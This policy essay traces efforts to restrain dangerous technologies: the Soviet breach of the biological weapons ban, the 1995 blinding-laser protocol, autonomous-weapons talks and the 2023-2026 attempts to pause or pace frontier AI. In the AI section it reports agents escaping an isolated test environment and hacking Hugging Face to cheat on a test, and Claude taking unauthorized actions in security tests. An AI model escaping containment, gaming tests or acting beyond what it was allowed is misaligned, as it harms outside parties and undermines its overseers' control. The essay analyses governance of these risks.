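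Soviet leaders had several reasons to cheat. Prominent scientists had persuaded them that the new genetic techniques that worried Berg and his colleagues could modernize Soviet weapons. They also suspected that the Americans were cheating. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information about a continuing program, which would have increased the suspicion. But the Soviet expansion began before the Senate's revelations, so the revelations could have reinforced the decision but did not cause it.

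The CIA stockpile suggests that a government needs to verify its own agencies' compliance with a ban. Nixon had given a direct order to agencies under his command, and part of his government still failed to carry it out.

### How the Soviet program came to light

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, by then one of the best-informed outsiders, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He and his colleagues established that the laboratory was the source only after Russia let them investigate in 1992.

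Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, gave the decisive evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and sent a team to visit several sites in 1991, but Soviet officials kept denying the program. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted to the program and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States on a series of visits, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years.

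The violation therefore lasted about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed, and outsiders learned of it through a deadly accident and a defector. The lack of inspections also made false accusations harder to settle. In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists concluded that the main physical evidence, yellow spots on leaves, was bee droppings, but the government never formally withdrew the charge.

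Inspections might not have uncovered the Soviet program quickly. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any ordinary treaty would give them. They still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons, which they did partly by tracing its imports. Inspections can make cheating slower and more expensive, and help an honest government clear itself, but a determined state may still hide a program for years.

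### Programs, use and compliance

The convention has been most successful at discouraging countries from having these weapons. France outlawed them in 1972, and South Africa closed a secret program in the 1990s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no country openly has a program today. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That is plausible, though the weapons' limited military appeal must have helped.

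The norm against using biological weapons in war has held better still. Since 1945 no government has openly used them on a battlefield. Iraq under Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons repeatedly in the 1980s and later had biological weapons, but is not known to have used the biological ones. Fear of retaliation may explain this restraint as well as any taboo does.

The Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States, broke its promise not to develop biological weapons, and some countries may still be breaking it. The State Department says North Korea has a dedicated national program, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) describes Russia and North Korea as known to have active offensive programs. Both governments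 deny it, and much of the American evidence is secret, so "known" is stronger than the public record supports.

The United States did not restart its offensive program when it learned how badly the Soviet Union had cheated. A country can keep to a limit that its main rival is breaking, at least if it has another way to deter that rival. The United States had nuclear weapons for that purpose, but it is hard to name an equivalent for a country that fell behind in AI.

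### Why the verification talks collapsed

After the Soviet admission and the discoveries in Iraq, members of the convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to make compliance easier to check. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation.

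In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. By Wampler's account, it doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared harm to defensive research and to companies' trade secrets. The doubt about verification was serious because weapons laboratories and vaccine plants use much of the same equipment, a difficulty Joy had described a year earlier. Biotechnology companies also had a legitimate interest in keeping foreign inspectors away from their processes.

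The concern about defensive research is harder to judge. Nixon's order had allowed work on offensive uses if it was needed to develop defenses. In September 2001 three New York Times reporters revealed secret American projects of this sort. The government considered them legal, but an inspector would have had trouble telling them apart from the early stages of a weapons program. Critics could reasonably suspect that Washington was protecting work it would have objected to in another country.

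Other governments disliked parts of the draft too, but none was willing to carry on without the United States. That December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

### The talks in 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to consider it and six other topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia and Iran have recently been the most vocal objectors.

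The American position has become less clear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI verification system. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), no plan followed. American officials held an event in Geneva in December 2025 but talked mostly about AI and hardly mentioned verification. Russia blocked the agenda of the convention's annual meeting the same week. When the working group met in August 2026, the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally binding".

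By the end of that session, delegates had formally or provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But governments can still go back on every agreed paragraph if they cannot agree on the whole. One remaining dispute is about trade and has little to do with inspections. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse exports, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains. Governments had already failed to agree on a treaty on human cloning because they disagreed over a related question.

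The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that the process could collapse without one. Members continue to accuse each other of violations and have no agreed way to settle the accusations. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had American support, and only China voted with it. In May 2026 a Russian ambassador accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026) adds that Germany had just failed to submit its annual report on its biological activities for the first time in forty years. These reports are members' main source of routine information about one another, and nobody checks them.

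The working group's last session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). A complete agreement would give the convention new bodies for scientific advice and for cooperation, but no inspectors. For verification, the draft would only set up another group to develop possible measures, some of which might eventually be binding.

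## The ban on blinding laser weapons

In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have fielded them in significant numbers. They had banned biological weapons after several armies had stockpiled them. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls the 1995 agreement the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon that nobody had used on the battlefield. People who want to ban a technology early usually cite this agreement, because armies in the First World War ignored the other common example, an 1899 ban on projectiles that spread poison gas. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof criticizes its use as a precedent but still considers it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon (Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*).

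Lasers may have been used against people's eyes before the ban. British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran-Iraq War.

### The weapons of the early 1990s

The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a small point on the retina, which makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense. A fairly low-energy laser can therefore do irreparable damage. Binoculars make the damage worse because they gather more of the beam.

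Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. The Army sent two Stingray systems to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. The Laser Countermeasure System, designed to be mounted on an M16 rifle, was the closest to production. The Army said this weapon could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. On August 31, 1995, the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty, as part of a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500.

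Officially, this weapon was for finding and disabling enemy sights and sensors. But a laser aimed at ordinary binoculars leaves them undamaged and blinds the person looking through them.

In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet that openly listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the weapon's main uses. The device weighed 73 pounds with its tripod. Norinco advertised that it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometers, and the eye of someone using a magnifying sight at up to five.

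### Two decades of indifference and a quick agreement

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few governments interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

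The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Eye doctors, psychiatrists, laser specialists and government officials took part. They spent one meeting comparing blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC answered that blindness is exceptionally disabling. A critic on Just Security, a website about national security law, later called this an insensitive view of disabled people and found it odd that the law forbids lasers meant to blind but allows lasers meant to kill. Human Rights Watch gave the ban's opponents a better answer, arguing that soldiers would often go on to shoot an enemy they had blinded, so blinding would probably not replace killing.

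The campaign got its opportunity when France asked for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty consists of a general agreement and separate protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon. Most governments wanted to use the conference to tighten the protocol on landmines, but Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new protocol. By January 1995, twenty-five countries supported a protocol on lasers, and the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks that opposed one.

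Doswald-Beck, who worked for the ICRC at the time, recalls that the American and Chinese weapons helped the campaign, though they at first looked like bad news. Officials could no longer believe that such weapons were far off. Governments had mostly ignored blinding lasers for two decades, then agreed on a ban within months of seeing one on sale. This complicates the idea that a technology is easiest to stop while it is still distant.

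The American reversal took less than a year. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs, which prompted a high-level review in the Department of Defense. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On September 1, one day after the Army awarded a contract for the Laser Countermeasure System, Perry announced that the department prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that Perry had chosen his words to protect the existing programs. But on October 5 the department ordered the Army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System, the most advanced of them.

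The conference opened in Vienna on September 25. China had taken no position beforehand, but its delegate said on the second day that it was ready to negotiate. The delegates set aside four half-days for lasers and adopted Protocol IV on October 13. They failed to finish the landmine rules, which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, lists as the conference's other main task.

### What the protocol bans

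The central article of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they also have other combat uses. It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

| Weapon or activity | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon designed to blind permanently | Banned, even if the weapon has other functions |
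| Supplying such a weapon to a state or anyone else | Banned |
| Developing, making or storing such a weapon | Not banned |
| Dazzlers, which blind temporarily | Not banned |
| Range-finders and lasers that guide other weapons | Allowed, with precautions against blinding people |
| Lasers used against optical equipment that blind someone incidentally | Allowed, with the same precautions |

The ICRC had wanted a much simpler rule. Its first proposal began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Britain and the United States objected that their soldiers routinely used laser range-finders and might face war crimes charges if one accidentally blinded somebody. Britain said it would have to restrict ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the victims of blinding deserved more concern than possible war criminals. The compromise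 put the duty on governments, which must take "all feasible precautions" and train their forces to avoid blinding people.

Delegates also disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans thought it covered weapons with blinding as one of several functions, while the French thought it covered only weapons with no other function. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the broader meaning into the text. Ten countries wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Fifteen governments later said they would have liked a stricter protocol.

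The protocol was acceptable largely because it did not restrict any laser that armies already relied on. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes a rule that did interfere with how militaries fought. Between the world wars, naval powers agreed that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them. Surfacing to give the warning left a submarine vulnerable, because the merchant ship could ram it or radio for help, and all sides abandoned the rule during the Second World War.

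The narrow wording leaves it unclear whether the ban covers blinding people through binoculars and gun sights. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone through binoculars cannot count as incidental, since aiming a laser at binoculars has no other effect. That is a sensible reading, but the protocol mentions optical equipment without distinguishing binoculars from electronic sensors, so an army that wanted to use such a laser could argue that the blinding was incidental.

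### How much armies gave up

Human Rights Watch interviewed people involved in the American programs and concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. In a major war, guided missiles and other long-range weapons could already do most of what the lasers were meant to do. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit anything, or by how much it had missed. The lasers were also heavy, expensive and unreliable.

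This conclusion suited an organization campaigning for a ban, but the Pentagon's behavior also supports it. Perry found little enthusiasm for blinding weapons among senior officers, and one of his officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for them. The whole $275 million plan for the rifle-mounted laser equaled roughly 0.1% of one year's American defense budget.

There was still some demand for laser weapons. The Marine Corps wanted one of its own and ranked it fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. An Army general thought lasers would be ideal for peacekeeping, where soldiers want to use as little force as possible. But dazzlers can meet much of that need, and Crootof notes that American forces later used them in Iraq.

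The United States also had selfish reasons to want a ban. The weapons were small enough to spread to poorer armies and terrorists, and no goggles protected against every wavelength a laser might use. When the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted system, it said it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from proliferating. As with biological weapons, the United States gave up a weapon it hardly needed, hoping to keep it from its enemies, so the case is not a strong example of a country giving up a technology it badly wanted.

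Scharre and Lamberth warn against concluding that governments ban only useless weapons. Armies have mostly kept to an 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body, although police forces prefer these bullets because they stop people more reliably. But an army can win a war without expanding bullets or blinding lasers.

### Whether the ban has held

The protocol took effect in July 1998, and the United States formally joined in 2009. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no member had ever violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth still called the protocol a success in 2022.

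This record is encouraging, but the protocol is also fairly hard to violate. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, it has no inspections or sanctions and does not require members to declare what they own. A member violates Protocol IV only by using blinding lasers or transferring them to others, so a government could stockpile them without breaking it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to hide its biological weapons program because the treaty banned the weapons themselves. Widespread use of blinding lasers in battle would at least be hard to hide, because doctors can recognize laser burns on the retina.

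Dazzlers are the most likely way around the ban. When the ban took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that some of them could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". A laser that dazzles someone at one distance can blind someone closer. One precaution, described in the safety guide *Laser blinding weapons*, is to measure the distance first with an eye-safe range-finder. But the legal test is what the designers intended, which outsiders may be unable to establish. VICE's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* also points to a loophole in the phrase "unenhanced vision".

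Several governments have accused others of pointing lasers at their crews. In 2003 a laser illuminated two American helicopters near the North Korean border, and journalists suspected that it was a ZM-87, a Chinese weapon. North Korea has not joined the protocol, but China would have broken it if it supplied the weapon after joining in 1998. The United States said in 2018 that Chinese lasers in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two airmen, which China denied. The Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship in 2023 of temporarily blinding sailors, and Britain accused a Russian ship in 2025 of aiming lasers at its pilots. None of these governments reported permanent blindness, so the incidents show that people still use lasers against eyes but do not establish a violation.

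Most of the newer laser weapons are meant to destroy things. In May 2020 an American warship shot down a small drone with one, according to Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat*. These lasers are far more powerful than the ones Norinco was selling, and a stray or reflected beam could blind people a long way from the target. The protocol allows them as long as armies take precautions. If they become common, accidental blinding may become a bigger problem than deliberate blinding.

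### The talks on autonomous weapons

In 2015 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic proposed the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Crootof replied that armies were already using such weapons, that they could do things no other weapon could, and that nobody agreed on how to define them. The talks have so far gone as these objections would suggest. Members of the convention that banned the lasers took up the subject in 2013 and held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal expert group followed. At a review conference in November 2026, a clear majority supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus.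 *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) recounts how the two countries weakened the draft until, in the early hours of November 21, Russia got the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. Members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The consensus rule doesn't fully explain this outcome, since a single country could have blocked the laser ban too. The main opponent of that ban changed its mind in 1995 about a weapon its own officers hardly wanted, whereas Russia and the United States are still interested in autonomous weapons.

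## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

Since 2023, researchers, lawmakers and eventually the heads of AI companies have tried to slow the development of frontier AI. Nobody has yet limited its overall pace, but in 2026 companies and the US government paused some models and some training for days or weeks.

### The letter of March 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It cited human cloning and changes to the human germline, among others, as precedents.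 More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

The demand was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he founded an AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. If OpenAI had signed the letter, the pause would have looked partly successful even though little would have changed.

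The idea of a conditional pause gained support later that year. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should do this. Some companies made similar promises, which required no sacrifice until a model came near the threshold. Anthropic pledged to halt development if conditions became dangerous but later retreated from the pledge. According to Quartz, the company attributed the change to a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

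### Anthropic asks for the option to stop

In early June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. They worried that if AI systems designed and trained their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, people might lose control of the result.

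Favaro and Clark did not propose that Anthropic stop by itself, because they thought this would do little except change which company was in front. A useful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The parties would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. European governments never settled the last two questions for GM crops. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued might take the lead.

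Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. Nobody could verify that yet, so the promise did not yet oblige Anthropic to act, but the company also undertook to help develop ways to verify it. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project attributed Anthropic's call and the 2023 campaign to the same concern, and cited its own research disputing that self-improving software would become all-powerful.

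### Two models withdrawn by order

President Trump was trying to avoid restrictions at the time. On May 21 he had refused to sign an executive order on AI, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He signed a different version on June 2. It gave the government 30 days to review a new model, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that companies did not have to share information about their latest models.

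Ten days later his Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had launched three days before. This was the firmest restriction any government had yet placed on a frontier model. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

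Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide it into restricted tiers. Trump still opposed slowing AI, so officials presumably aimed to control who could use particular capabilities.

On June 10, two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

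### The Hugging Face break-in and the July letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's tests.

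On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed.

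The employees asked for much less than the 2023 signers did. They wanted to make a slowdown possible later, not to start one yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. But far fewer of the 2023 signers had any say over what the companies trained.

Meanwhile, both companies stopped some of their own work. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. It also deactivated the unreleased research model involved in the attack. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July in which Claude took unauthorized actions during security tests. It suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic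 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the suspended training has since resumed.

In its safety policy, OpenAI pledged to pause development if risk reached a level it defines as "critical", until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Such a pledge is hard to enforce when the company that made it also decides whether it applies.

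State lawmakers called the events a "warning shot." In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development, saying this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Over the weekend of September 12, Amodei went further than the July statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

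His plan had three steps, which he thought need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
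3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

For the third step, he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

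Amodei also said that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because companies would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people in any significant way or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for such dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 researchers could observe the problems directly, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

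This is a good argument about alignment research, but a weaker one about the other things a pause might have been for. In 2023 the signers had also asked for outside audits, new regulators and the tracking of large pools of compute, and work on those could have begun without a dangerous model. Three years later, Anthropic complained that earlier verification systems had taken decades to build and that the world did not have that long. But governments might have done little with a six-month pause in 2023, before any incident had alarmed them.

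According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed within a day that AI should slow down. Altman called the outside evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing.

Martin, a former Treasury official, describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He thinks they speak of pacing rather than pausing because of the industry's "collective fatalism", a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. So the technological completion conjecture, or something close to it, now influences what the companies ask for as well as what their critics think possible.

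The companies also had no shared definition of a slower pace. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht says it could mean a threshold for what models can do, a limit on how companies allocate compute, or a rule for dividing resources between running current models and developing new ones. At the time, he had seen little detailed response from the rest of the industry.

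### The answers from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI. On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That day he met more than 30 technology executives at the White House, and six of them, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an agreement with him.

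The agreement is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four requirements at length. Each company must:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and make sure they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways";
- have an internal team confirm that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
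- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- give an independent committee of its board of directors the job of overseeing all this.

None of the four requirements limits how fast anyone improves a model. The third resembles Amodei's step of using outside evaluators, but it does not guarantee them the same access as employees. The requirements omit his second and third steps, and they provide no protection from antitrust law, which may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Altman had said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption, but that applies only to what a company can do by itself. Leicht also mentions the worry that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating at all.

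Trump called the accord "morally binding". New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that it runs to fewer than 400 words and provides no way to hold a company liable for breaking it. Microsoft did not sign. Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had already committed to it. But the signers left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

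China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Leicht's co-author, Scott Singer, attributes this partly to China's suspicion that the United States wants to contain its economy. He thinks the position could change if Chinese companies find similar dangers in their own models. In late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear that he wanted little more, saying, "We're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

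Other governments wanted firmer rules. On September 21 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States and China, where the companies most likely to need such rules are based, did not sign.

### A proposed limit on capability

On November 30, the day Amodei published the essay calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, OpenAI made the most specific proposal so far. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than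 people AI can get* (2026).

They proposed to measure ability by perplexity, an idea from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. It falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that come next. The measure is simple and produces a single number, so it could serve as the kind of shared standard Leicht had said the industry needed to agree on.

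Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its prediction of text. Both companies had partly suspended reinforcement learning in the summer for safety reasons.

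Kaplan's objections do not rule out a better measure, and it is encouraging that two competitors are discussing numbers in public. But as of early December they had not agreed on a limit, and a proposal from OpenAI does not bind Google, Meta, xAI or any company in China.

### What stopped, and for how long

The actions that delayed something in 2026 make a short list.

| What stopped | Who imposed it | How long |
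|---|---|---|
| Public use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | June 12 to July 1 |
| Full release of GPT-5.6 | US officials | A delay, then release in tiers |
| Reinforcement learning at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| The research model in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Indefinitely |
| Riskier reinforcement learning at Anthropic | Anthropic | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
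| Rollout of a new OpenAI model, September 28 | OpenAI | No length announced |

These delays are small compared with the speed of the field. Favaro and Clark reported that the length of task a model can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. If OpenAI's two-week pause had halted all of the company's progress, the tasks its models could reliably complete would have been about 8% shorter than otherwise. The actual effect was probably smaller, because only one stage of training stopped. By the same calculation, a six-month halt at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months would have set models back by most of a doubling.

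AI passes the first two tests of a historical case more easily than biological weapons or blinding lasers did, because the models worked and their makers badly wanted to sell them. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so even a few weeks' delay meant giving up something of value. It is unclear whether the United States gave up anything of value when it abandoned its germ weapons.

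The companies also paused on purpose, but their motives were mixed. OpenAI had to repair its test environment after the attack anyway, and AI Impacts would not count a company that held back for fear of its own losses. But the attack harmed another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped some training after much less serious incidents. None of the voluntary pauses required competitors to pause too.

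The forced withdrawal is the more informative event for judging whether AI can be slowed. An agency forced a leading company to take its best models off the market within days of a launch, without a new law. That makes it hard to argue that governments cannot restrain frontier AI at all. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop training, because few people outside a company know when a training run has begun, whereas customers notice immediately when a model disappears.

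### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Some critics see the calls for restraint as a business strategy. Axios predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the same week it called for the option to pause. It could also afford mandatory testing and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. Amodei also assured readers that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, an outcome that critics would expect a market leader to favor.

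Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite such accusations. The fall in AI shares after the September appeals is some independent evidence in his favor, since investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to be profitable. A cap on the most capable models would also restrict the leaders first and give others time to catch up. These points answer the critics fairly well about a cap, but they do less to justify expensive requirements for every developer, including those far behind.

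A selfish motive would not make a slowdown less feasible, however. Dairy farmers helped keep margarine out of Canada for decades, and fossil fuel companies supported politicians who voted against nuclear power. Restraint has often lasted longer when somebody profited from it. But companies with such a motive might press for the rules that hurt their competitors most, even if those rules did little about dangerous models.

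## How technologies were slowed, and the counterpart of each method in AI

People have slowed technologies by a fairly small number of methods, and by 2026 somebody had tried or proposed a version of nearly every one for AI. The methods differ mainly in what they require. For example, a taboo among scientists requires a field small enough for them to know what their colleagues are doing, while a speed limit for aircraft requires only radar and a regulator.

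In a 2023 write-up for AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the group's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, though he warned that he was less confident than the write-up sounded. He thought the lesson most likely to carry over to AI was the power of social norms.

### Norms among researchers

Breaking a norm can do the violator far more harm than any legal penalty. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. In the cases he examined, norms were especially strong when they backed up an enforceable rule, because people then condemned anyone who broke the rule.

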